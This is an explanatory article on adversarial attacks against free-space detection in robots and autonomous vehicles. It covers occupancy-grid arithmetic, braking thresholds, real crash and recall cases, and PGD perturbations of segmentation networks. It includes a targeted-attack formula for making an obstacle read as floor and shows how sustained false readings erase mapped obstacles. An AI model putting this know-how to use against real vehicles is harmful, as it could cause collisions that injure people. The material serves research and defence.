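# Adversarial attacks on free-space detection in mobile robots and autonomous vehicles

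## What is free-space detection, and what errors can it make?

Free-space detection is the perception task of estimating where a robot or self-driving vehicle can move without hitting anything or leaving its permitted surface. A delivery robot uses it to get down a corridor, and a car uses it to stay on the road and avoid obstacles. The system uses data from cameras, depth cameras, LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) or a combination of these. It produces a labelled image or map that marks the free areas, and planning software looks for a route within them.

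Ordinary objects, such as a glass door or a chair with thin legs, can cause errors in a free-space estimate. Researchers have also caused errors on purpose by altering images, surfaces, laser signals and the data that vehicles share. Research on these adversarial attacks examines how an attacker can make occupied space look free, or free space look occupied, and what the machine then does.

### What counts as free

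In *Free Space Estimation using Occupancy Grids and Dynamic Object Detection*, Sahdev (2017) defines free space for a car in a city as the collision-free space in which the car can navigate, and adds that in most cases this is the road. Finding the road surface is not enough, though, because a stretch of asphalt may have a traffic island or a construction site on it, or may not connect to where the car is. In *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore call a region drivable only if it is traversable, free of obstacles, geometrically feasible and compatible with the vehicle's near-term motion.

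Off-road, there is no pavement to show where a vehicle can drive, so free space has to be defined by whether the ground is safe. *ORFD* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 12,198 pairs of camera images and LiDAR scans from Chinese woodland, farmland, grassland and countryside, and labels ground as traversable if it poses no threat to the vehicle. This is sometimes hard to judge, because short grass is safe but tall grass may hide a hole. Which ground is traversable also depends on the robot. *GND* (2024), a navigation dataset from university campuses, sorts terrain into five types because legged robots can climb stairs and curbs that stop wheeled ones, while fast wheeled robots can use roadways that would be dangerous for slow legged ones.

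Unoccupied volume is space with nothing solid in it. A drone can plan in unoccupied volume directly, but a wheeled robot can't, because the air above a descending staircase is also unoccupied. A corridor robot needs unoccupied volume up to its own height, above ground that can support it and that it is allowed to use.

### From a chair to a planned path

Suppose a robot with a LiDAR is driving down a corridor and a chair stands two metres ahead. The steps below follow the documentation for *costmap_2d*, a mapping package in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of open-source robot software.

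A laser pulse hits a chair leg and returns, which gives the leg's distance and direction from the sensor. Software converts this point from the sensor's coordinates into those of the corridor, using the robot's estimate of its own position. (If that estimate is too old, the navigation software stops the robot.) The point falls into one cell of a grid laid over the floor. Marking sets that cell to occupied, and clearing sets the cells along the ray between the sensor and that cell to free, on the assumption that anything solid in them would have stopped the pulse.

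The grid may have several layers of height, but the planner receives a flat version in which each column of cells becomes a single value, so a shoe and a table at the same spot get the same cost. The software then inflates every obstacle so that the planner can treat the robot as a point and still keep its body clear. The robot's centre may not enter cells closer to an obstacle than the robot's radius, and beyond those cells the cost falls with distance. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (İşleyen, van de Molengraft and Arslan, 2025) does the equivalent by shrinking the free space by the robot's radius plus a safety margin before planning.

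*Costmap 2D*, a page in the documentation of Nav2, the ROS 2 navigation package, gives an example configuration with a robot radius of 0.22 metres, 5-centimetre cells and inflation out to 0.55 metres. If the corridor is 1.5 metres wide and the chair takes up half a metre along one wall, the remaining gap of one metre leaves a band 0.56 metres wide for the robot's centre, and the path bends around the chair. If the chair is missing from the grid, the band is 1.06 metres wide and the shortest path may run straight through the chair. Inflation does not prevent this, because it adds a margin only around obstacles already in the grid.

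### Free space from images and depth

A camera doesn't measure distance, so free-space detection usually starts from appearance. *ROD* (2025), a paper on off-road driving, treats the task as semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns a class to every pixel. The network learns from labelled examples. In *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models*, An, Sevastopoulos and Makedon (2024) drove a robot through university buildings and automatically labelled a camera frame as traversable if the wheels had kept above 1 metre per second over a 2.5-second window, the robot was moving forwards or turning, and a laser had found nothing within 1.2 metres. This saves a great deal of manual work, but an obstacle that the laser tends to miss can end up in the training data as an example of open floor.

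Zhao and colleagues note that a pixel mask depends on perspective and carries no direct metric information. The system must therefore convert it into distances on the ground. A simple way is to assume a flat floor, but a small error in the mask can then become a large error in distance. For a camera half a metre above the floor, the foot of a chair two metres away appears about 14 degrees below the horizon. If the network mislabels the lowest 25 centimetres of the chair as floor, the line of sight just above that strip meets the floor at four metres, so the free space appears to end at four metres instead of two.

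Depth gives a more direct test for free space, and two cameras side by side can measure it. They record the same object at slightly different horizontal positions. This shift is the disparity $d$, and the distance to the object is $Z = fB/d$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the spacing between the cameras. On a flat floor, disparity falls steadily from the bottom of the image towards the horizon. An upright chair has nearly the same disparity over many rows, so it stands out from the floor. Methods based on "v-disparity" count how often each disparity occurs in each image row and use this pattern to fit the ground. Points above the fitted ground are obstacles, and points below it may belong to a hole or a stair.

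Sahdev projects the disparities onto a top-down grid and searches each column outwards from the car. Free space ends at the first cell whose occupancy score passes a threshold, and everything behind that cell counts as occupied. The method is fast, but Sahdev reports that its results depend heavily on the threshold. Min and colleagues use surface normals, the directions in which small patches of surface face. Points on a flat road lie at many depths but share nearly the same normal, and in the group's tests, adding normals to the camera image helped more than adding raw depth.

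### The occupancy grid

A single laser reading can be wrong, so if a robot cleared or marked cells on one reading, its map would flicker. An occupancy grid instead stores an estimated probability that each cell is occupied. Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, the online reissue of an early paper on the method, works out the ideal case of a perfect sensor. If the sensor measures a distance $r$, the cells before $r$ have probability 0, the cell at $r$ has probability 1, and the cells behind it stay at 1/2 because the reading gives no information about them.

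Real sensors need softer numbers and many readings. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013), in *OctoMap*, a widely used 3D version of the grid, store the log-odds of each cell,

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and with a neutral starting value of $p = 0.5$, Bayes' rule turns into addition:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + L_{\text{reading}}.$$

For their laser scanners, they assumed a 0.7 probability that a cell is occupied if a reading ends in it, and a 0.4 probability if a reading passes through it. The first kind of reading adds $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ to the cell's log-odds of occupancy, and the second adds $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$.

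The cell with the chair leg starts at $L = 0$. Three "occupied" readings bring it to 2.54, a probability of about 0.93. If the chair stays where it is but later readings pass through the cell, six "free" readings lower the probability to 0.53 and a seventh lowers it to 0.43. A planner that treats anything below 0.5 as free would then treat the cell as free, even though the chair is still there. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second delivers seven readings in 0.7 seconds.

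Hornung and colleagues limit each cell's occupancy probability to between 0.12 and 0.97 so that the map responds quickly to change. Without these limits, a cell with a hundred "occupied" readings would need 209 "free" ones, or about 21 seconds, to switch to free, and the map would keep a chair for that long after someone had carried it off. With the limits in place, nine "free" readings are enough, so 0.9 seconds of false readings can erase a chair that is still there, even if the robot has observed it all afternoon.

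This arithmetic relies on two assumptions, and attackers can exploit both. First, the addition is correct only if the errors of successive readings are independent given the state of the cell. Random noise roughly satisfies this condition, but a pane of glass or a deliberate disturbance produces the same wrong reading ten times a second, and the grid counts every repetition as new evidence. Second, Elfes estimates each cell separately from its neighbours, because a map of 100 by 100 cells has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible configurations, too many to compute over. The basic update therefore does not represent a chair as an object, and has no term for how unlikely it is that part of one has vanished.

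The same rule merges sensors. If one sensor gives a cell probability $P_1$ and another $P_2$, and neither outcome was more likely beforehand, Elfes combines them as

$$P = \frac{P_1P_2}{P_1P_2+(1-P_1)(1-P_2)}.$$

With a laser at 0.7 and a camera confidently wrong at 0.1, the result is 0.21. The correct sensor loses the vote.

### Learned maps

Newer driving systems often replace the hand-written update with a network trained to produce the map directly. Some of these networks output a top-down grid around the vehicle, which suits planners because each cell represents a patch of ground. The grid contains little information about height, which *Dr.Occ* (2026) gives as a reason for the move to 3D occupancy, where the network labels small cubes of space called voxels. The idea came from indoor robot navigation, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of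 street-scene datasets. In *SDGOCC* (2025), the network takes images from around the car and a LiDAR point cloud, the set of 3D points that the sensor produces, and labels each voxel with a semantic class, simply "occupied", or "unknown".

Unlike a ray-traced grid, these networks can fill in areas that no sensor has measured. Some of the single-camera methods that Zhao and colleagues review predict road layout beyond the visible evidence, which is useful behind a parked van, where the road probably does continue. But the prediction is still a guess, and the map may present it in the same form as a measurement. The networks also depend on LiDAR for their training labels, which researchers build by combining scans from many frames, as *Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) describes. A surface that LiDAR registers poorly can therefore be missing from the labels.

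### Why unknown space needs its own label

Space is unknown when the sensors have given no usable evidence that it is free or occupied, as with the floor behind a chair or the far side of a corner. Hornung and colleagues state that a robot can plan collision-free paths only through areas that measurements have covered and found free, so their map keeps unmeasured volumes distinct from free ones. A raw point cloud doesn't contain this distinction because it lists only the places where something reflected a pulse, and an absence of points could mean open air or no measurement.

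A probability alone also does not fully settle whether a cell is free. After six "free" readings, the chair cell stood at 0.53 because its evidence conflicted, which is almost the same value as a cell that no pulse has ever reached. İşleyen and colleagues use two thresholds and classify a cell as free below the lower one, occupied above the upper one and unknown in between. With a lower threshold of, say, 0.2, the chair cell would need ten "free" readings to count as free and would pass through "unknown" on the way.

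Planners are designed to treat unknown cells in different ways. Sahdev treats everything behind the first obstacle as occupied. İşleyen's robot stays inside known free space and heads for the edge of that space, where it can measure new areas. Nav2 has a setting for tracking unknown space, but it is off by default, and unknown space then counts as free. The obstacle layer in the older ROS package has the same default.

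That default lets a robot set off through a building it has only partly mapped, but it is poor for security. An attacker who can only blind a sensor still creates unknown space, which this setting treats as free. Nav2 is more careful with pulses that never return, which could mean an empty hall or a surface that absorbed the light. By default, according to Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, it does not use these infinite readings to clear cells. A missing echo therefore does not erase a chair that is already in the map, but an echo from beyond the chair does.

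### The two errors

In their safety argument, İşleyen and colleagues explicitly assume that all the space the map marks as free is always free in reality. False free space is space that the map marks as free when it isn't, which violates this assumption. If the map instead fails to mark some free space as free, the safety argument still holds, but the robot has less room to move.

| | Perception marks | Actually there | Ordinary causes |
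|---|---|---|---|
| **False free space** | Free | An obstacle, a drop or another hazard | Glass, descending stairs, thin legs, a table top above the laser beam |
| **False obstacle** | Occupied | Free space | Stray reflections, a person who has already walked on, a beam high above the robot |

A false obstacle usually costs a detour or a stop, and false free space can cost a collision or a fall.

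Many ordinary errors result from where the sensor points. A LiDAR that scans one horizontal plane detects only the parts of a chair at that height. If it is mounted low, it can detect the legs but miss the seat above them. If it is mounted higher, it may detect only the central post of an office chair and miss the feet that stick out around it. *Positive and negative obstacle avoidance system and method for a mobile robot* (LaFary and Paul, 2014), a patent granted to the robot maker Adept Technology, addresses this problem as well as "negative obstacles" such as gaps, holes and descending stairs. A horizontal beam passes over the top step just as it would over level floor.

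Detecting overhanging objects requires a 3D sensor and a suitable height limit. The ROS documentation recommends ignoring points above a level slightly higher than the robot. If the limit is too low, the software discards obstacles the robot could hit, such as a table edge, and if it is too high, the software marks a doorway as blocked because of the top of the door frame.

Glass is worse, because a sensor pointed straight at it can still return a misleading distance. *Glass Confidence Maps Building Based on Neural Networks Using Laser Range-finders*, by Jiang, Miyagusuku and colleagues, explains that laser range-finders detect glass only at certain angles. At other angles, the pulse passes through and reflects off the wall behind. Ray tracing then treats the reading as evidence that the cells containing the pane are free, even if the pane is a closed door. *TOPGN* (2024) recovers some of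 the missing information by looking for a characteristic bell-shaped pattern in the strength of the returns. It improved the F-score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by at least 12.74% over the next-best method in its comparison.

The mapping software can also create holes, even when the sensor data is perfect. Hornung and colleagues fed a simulated, noise-free laser scan of a flat surface into their grid, and the resulting map had gaps in the surface. At shallow angles, a ray to a farther point passes through cells that an earlier ray had just marked as occupied, and clears them. They fix this by treating one sweep of the scanner as a single update, in which any cell that receives both "occupied" and "free" is updated as occupied.

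### Deliberate errors

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a sensor's input that someone has chosen in order to cause a particular perception error. An and colleagues give an indoor example. Their segmentation model has parameters $\theta$ and receives an image $x$ whose correct labels are $y$. During training, the parameters move so as to reduce the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a measure of how wrong the output is. The attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the image:

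$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{with every pixel change at most } \varepsilon.$$

The attack uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image by a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, after each step, pulls the image back within a limit, $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is capped at 0.01 to keep the change slight. The attacked model labelled parts of nearby walls and obstacles as free space, and some free floor as obstacles. The same procedure can cause both errors because raising the loss does not specify which error the model should make. An attacker who wants the model to miss a particular chair has to write that into the objective.

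In work on LiDAR and object detection, a removal attack makes a real obstacle disappear from perception, and an injection attack makes perception report an obstacle that does not exist. A removal attack does not always create false free space. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the camera's object detector but the LiDAR still marks the pedestrian's cells as occupied, a planner that uses the occupancy grid will still go around the pedestrian.

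An and colleagues' attack is a white-box attack, meaning that it needs access to the model's internals, in this case to compute gradients. A black-box attack works without that access. The attacker can, for instance, send the model many inputs and observe the outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. An adaptive attack is also designed around the defence it has to defeat. White-box attacks are the natural way to look for a model's weak points, but they assume access that an outsider may not have.

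Attacks also differ in where the change enters. A digital attack edits the data after the sensor has recorded it, as An and colleagues did with stored images. To do this to a moving robot, an attacker would need access to its software or data links. A physical attack changes the scene or the signal that reaches the sensor. A common form is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a vision model err when it comes into view. The patch has to work despite printing, changing light, and a camera whose distance and angle shift with every frame, while a perturbation computed for one fixed image does not. Studies of both kinds report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error, but the criterion for success varies by study. A high rate on stored images is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a robot that approaches the same chair over several seconds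 and keeps updating its map.

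## Why is a false free-space error usually worse than a false obstacle?

A false obstacle usually only makes the planner stop the robot or steer around it. False free space is more dangerous because nothing triggers the planner to brake, so the robot continues at full speed.

In the 1.5-metre corridor described above, a phantom obstacle the size of the chair forces the robot to make a small detour. A phantom 65 centimetres wide in the middle of the corridor leaves 42.5 centimetres on either side, too little for a robot 44 centimetres across, so the robot has to wait or find another way. It can keep scanning while it waits, and may find that the obstacle was never there. After a false free-space error, braking can prevent a collision only if the chair reappears on the map while the robot is still farther from it than its stopping distance.

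### Stopping distance

Suppose a vehicle moves at speed $v$, and a time $t$ passes between the obstacle's appearance in the map and the moment the brakes act. The vehicle covers $vt$ in that time. Braking at a constant deceleration $a$ then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. The total is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², covers 8.3 metres during the delay and 23.1 metres while braking, so it needs about 31 metres to stop. An indoor robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and gentler braking at 1 m/s², covers 0.45 metres during the delay and 1.13 metres while braking, or about 1.6 metres in total.

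Small delays matter because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If a perception error hides an obstacle until the car is one stopping distance away, the car stops just in time. If the error lasts half a second longer, the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h, and if it lasts a full second longer, at 51 km/h. The robot with the chair two metres ahead has about 0.4 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.28 seconds, or less than three scans at ten scans a second.

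### How sure should the planner be?

Let $p$ be the probability that a cell is occupied. If the robot drives into the cell, its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{crash}}$. If it stops, the stop is wasted only when the cell was free, so the expected cost of the mistake is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$. Driving on is the better choice when

$$p\,C_{\text{crash}} < (1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}}+C_{\text{crash}}}.$$

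If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, so the planner should treat a cell as free only if its probability of being occupied is below about 0.1%. The table applies several thresholds to the earlier chair cell at 0.93. It uses the same sensor model at ten scans a second but doesn't limit the cell's probability.

| Cost of a crash, in stops | Treat as free below | False "free" readings needed to erase the chair | Time |
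|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 0.7 s |
| 10 | 9.1% | 12 | 1.2 s |
| 100 | 0.99% | 18 | 1.8 s |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 24 | 2.4 s |

A planner that counts every cell with an occupancy probability below 50% as free therefore treats a crash as no worse than a stop. A stricter threshold slows a removal attack, though a steady false signal still succeeds eventually. It also makes an injection attack easier. With a threshold of 0.1%, for example, a single false "occupied" reading raises a cell from just below the threshold to about 0.23%, which is enough to stop the robot.

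The rule is hard to apply literally to a real occupancy grid. Hornung and colleagues never let a cell's occupancy probability fall below 0.12, so if a crash is treated as more than about seven times as bad as a stop, no cell in their map would qualify as free. A planner using that map needs a looser threshold, and the stored numbers are then safer to read as scores than as actual chances of a collision.

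If a path crosses 100 cells and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being occupied, the chance of at least one obstacle is 9.5%. Neighbouring cells are rarely independent, since a chair fills several at once, but the planner should still apply the threshold to the whole path rather than to each cell.

The largest uncertainty is in how much harm stops and crashes cause. The derivation treats all stops as equally harmful and all crashes as equally harmful, but real incidents show how much the harm from each can vary. The incidents below are ordinary failures, not attacks.

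### Missed obstacles on real roads

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph (119 km/h) into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the system did not detect the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object, so it did not slow the car, warn the driver or apply the emergency brakes.

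With the delay and deceleration used above, a car at that speed needs about 108 metres to stop. The line of sight at the intersection was 345 metres, or up to 10.4 seconds of travel. The truck was not across the lane for all of that time, but the NTSB concluded that either driver could have acted in time to prevent the crash. It found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

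At the time of the Williston crash, automatic braking systems were not designed for crossing traffic, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, found no defect in the design of Tesla's. But the result was the same as with any false free space, in that the car did not brake although the road was blocked. In 2019 a similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, and NTSB again cited overreliance on automation, as well as Tesla's failure to limit its use to the conditions it was designed for.

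Missed obstacles can also cause little harm. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions that NHTSA cited and nine more that Waymo reported during the investigation, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, so some may have been planning errors rather than false free space.

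The recall was largely a formality, because Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 26 December 2024. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). The update made these collisions less likely but did not end them. In April 2025, a Waymo stopped behind another car at a closed gate in Atlanta, according to a crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The gate arm rose to let the first car through, and the Waymo then hit the arm at 5 mph.

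Speed explains much of the difference in severity between the Williston crash and hitting a gate arm. A car at 60 km/h has about 120 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as a robot at 1.5 metres per second. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" feature, which lets a user move a car around a parking area by phone, operates in conditions closer to a mobile robot's than motorway driving does. NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026. It had reports of about 100 crashes linked to the feature but no injuries or deaths, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

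A slow indoor robot may therefore be right to use a looser threshold than a car. If bumping into a chair is only ten times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot can accept a 9% chance that the chair is there. This reasoning doesn't apply at the top of a staircase, where the damage depends on the height of the fall and the robot's weight, however slowly the robot was moving.

### Braking for nothing

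NHTSA's investigation of "phantom braking" in Tesla cars supports the view that false obstacles usually do little harm. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers complained that the cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead in the lane. NHTSA's *PE22002 Close Resume* (2026) describes typical speed drops of 10–20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900 reports and no crashes.

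NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2 July 2026). The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. New reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and none of the cars came to a complete stop. However, their drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and a driverless car has nobody on board to do that.

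The record of Cruise, a robotaxi company, is less reassuring. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) counts 7,632 hard-braking events and finds that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. This is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. If those crashes were as harmful as hitting an obstacle, a hard-braking event would do on average at least 1/760 as much harm as hitting one, and the assumed cost ratio of 1,000 would be too high.

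That estimate is rough. The agency selected the 7,632 events by how sharply the car slowed, so they include stops for real hazards. Being hit from behind may also be less severe than driving into a truck. Still, the figures show that the way a vehicle stops affects how much harm results. NHTSA also reviewed cases in which Cruise vehicles became immobilised. None led to a crash or injury, but the agency warned that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stands.

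Motorcyclists are especially exposed to sudden braking. In April 2024, two rear-ended test cars from the robotaxi company Zoox within four days. In Las Vegas, by Zoox's account, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, the software wrongly expected a collision with a motorcycle that was moving between lanes. The cyclist and the motorcycle were both real, but a false obstacle could trigger the same braking. Zoox initially argued that neither problem was a defect, but it recalled the software in 2025. NHTSA has closed its investigation (*PE24015 Close Resume*).

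Ordinary emergency brakes can cause the same problem. NHTSA's *EA24002 Open Resume* reports 1,294 complaints that the collision-mitigation brakes on Honda CR-V and Accord cars had activated without cause. Of these, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Including Honda's records and other data, NHTSA (2024) counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the fault. Many of these are drivers' unproven allegations, but they make it hard to treat Tesla's crash-free record as typical of false braking.

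The planner's penalty for stopping should therefore depend on the traffic behind. Suppose a motorcycle is following so closely that a hard stop has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an equally serious crash. Even if the stop has no other downside, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The planner should then need stronger evidence before braking hard, and it may do better to brake gently at first while it collects more readings.

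### When false alarms make the system less cautious

A robot that keeps stopping for nothing is of little use, so engineers have a reason to make it less sensitive, for example by requiring sensors to agree. In the Williston car, the emergency brakes could respond to an object that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected it too. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, independently of the other. Requiring both to detect an object cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the share of missed obstacles from 5% to almost 10%.

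Another way is to delay the response. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. A feature called "action suppression" then held back any planned braking for one second while it alerted the safety driver. Uber's engineers had added the feature to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

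One second of braking at 6 m/s² slows a car by about 22 km/h. That probably would not have prevented the collision, but it could have made the impact less severe. Uber also told investigators that it did not enable emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" (preliminary NTSB report, quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg*, 2018). The company relied on the human operator to intervene.

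False obstacles may do more harm than causing unnecessary stops. An attacker who repeatedly creates them, for example by placing a mirror where it misleads a LiDAR, might lead an operator to raise the braking threshold or lengthen the delay before braking. The vehicle would then respond more slowly to real obstacles, even after the attacker had gone.

A car can also respond too weakly to a hazard it has detected. Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because, on faster roads, its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but still drive into water they might not be able to cross (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

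### Detours into danger

Steering around a false obstacle is safe only if the alternative route is safe. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo does not say any of the other hazards were false. But a planner that leaves its lane to avoid a real hazard can do the same for a false one, and an attacker may only need to make the correct lane look worse than the closed one.

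Waymo updated the software in June 2026, but in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways after robotaxis had entered active construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway operations across the United States. It then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of affected vehicles at 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

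A late stop can also leave a vehicle inside a hazard. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that met heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped inside the scene. It had moved into the unknown space behind the smoke as though it were free. Nobody was hurt, and the car reversed with guidance from a remote worker before first responders closed two of the three lanes with cones.

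## How can a changed camera image turn an obstacle into free floor or road?

None of the road incidents above involved an attack. To cause such an error deliberately through a camera, an attacker has to change the scores that a segmentation network computes. The network scores every class at each pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. If "chair" scores 0.6 higher than "floor" at one pixel of the chair in the corridor, the attacker has to shift the difference by slightly more than 0.6 to change the label to "floor", and has to change enough of the chair's pixels this way to affect the detected free space.

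### Following the gradient

The attack uses the same calculation as training. In training, software runs an image through the network, measures the loss, and works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. An attacker who has the model continues the backward pass to the image and learns, for each colour value of each pixel, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.

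Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this gradient in a single step, moving every value up or down by the full limit $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the small-step attack introduced earlier, recomputes the gradient after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update, which in the notation used earlier is

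$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

$\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original image. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.004$, a pixel value of 0.500 whose gradient stays positive moves to 0.504, then 0.508, then 0.510, and stays there.

Because $y$ holds the correct labels, this update pursues any error at all. Chair pixels might become "wall", which makes no difference to a planner that avoids walls too. If the model has only two classes, free and not free, every error on the chair is false free space, but the attack still spends part of its effort on turning real floor into obstacles. An attacker who wants the chair to become floor replaces $y$ with a false answer and reverses the sign:

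$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y^{\text{target}}))\big).$$

The target $y^{\text{target}}$ is "floor" at the chair's pixels and the network's original output everywhere else. The update now lowers the loss, so the network's output moves towards this target.

Fooling a segmentation model is harder than fooling a classifier that gives one label per image. The loss averages over all pixels, and neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping parts of the image, so a change that helps the attack at one pixel can weaken it at another. Pixels that the model already misclassifies also keep contributing to the gradient. *SegPGD* (2022) reports that ordinary PGD needs many iterations to produce effective segmentation attacks, and that a version adapted to segmentation converges faster and produces stronger attacks.

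### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Take 10,000 inputs with a mean absolute weight of 0.01, and let the score be the lead of "floor" over "chair", which starts at −0.6. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

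$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.$$

The score ends at +0.4, so the model labels the pixel as floor, although no input has changed by more than 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

Random noise of the same size is almost harmless because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the weighted sum typically shifts by only 0.01, a hundredth of the shift an attacker achieves. A robot can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that looks no worse.

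Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how well this explanation applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the path from an image to its attacked version than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The arithmetic is still a good guide to the way many small changes can combine, but it does not predict how far a given network's score will move. This non-linearity is also a good reason to recompute the gradient at every step, as PGD does.

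### The indoor-robot study

An and colleagues tested PGD on images from a Summit-XL Steel, a wheeled mobile robot. An operator used a game controller to drive it through hallways at the University of Texas at Arlington, collecting 3,324 colour images. Frames that passed the speed and laser checks described earlier became "positive" examples of traversable scenes. From the rest, the team manually removed scenes with little or no free space and labelled those with both free space and obstacles "challenging".

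The team mainly used SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network in which any part of the image can influence how any other part is labeled. They took a version already trained on street scenes, trained it further on 1,628 positive frames, and tested it on 492 challenging ones. The indoor training images were therefore mostly open floor, while the test images contained chairs, tables and people.

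The paper reports a total of 2,553 images, with 2,010 positive and 443 challenging, but these add up to 2,453, and 443 is fewer than the 492 used for testing. A misprint of 443 for 543 would explain both discrepancies. More seriously, the paper explains how the team labelled whole frames but not how it produced the pixel-level masks needed to score a segmentation.

The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover together for each class, then averages the results over the classes. The team ran the same comparison on two other networks, DeepLabv3 and PSPNet, with the attack limited to 0.01 throughout.

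| Condition | SegFormer | DeepLabv3 | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.881 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Attacked | 0.787 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Attacked, after adversarial training | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Attacked, with the hidden-layer loss added | 0.865 | 0.836 | 0.828 |

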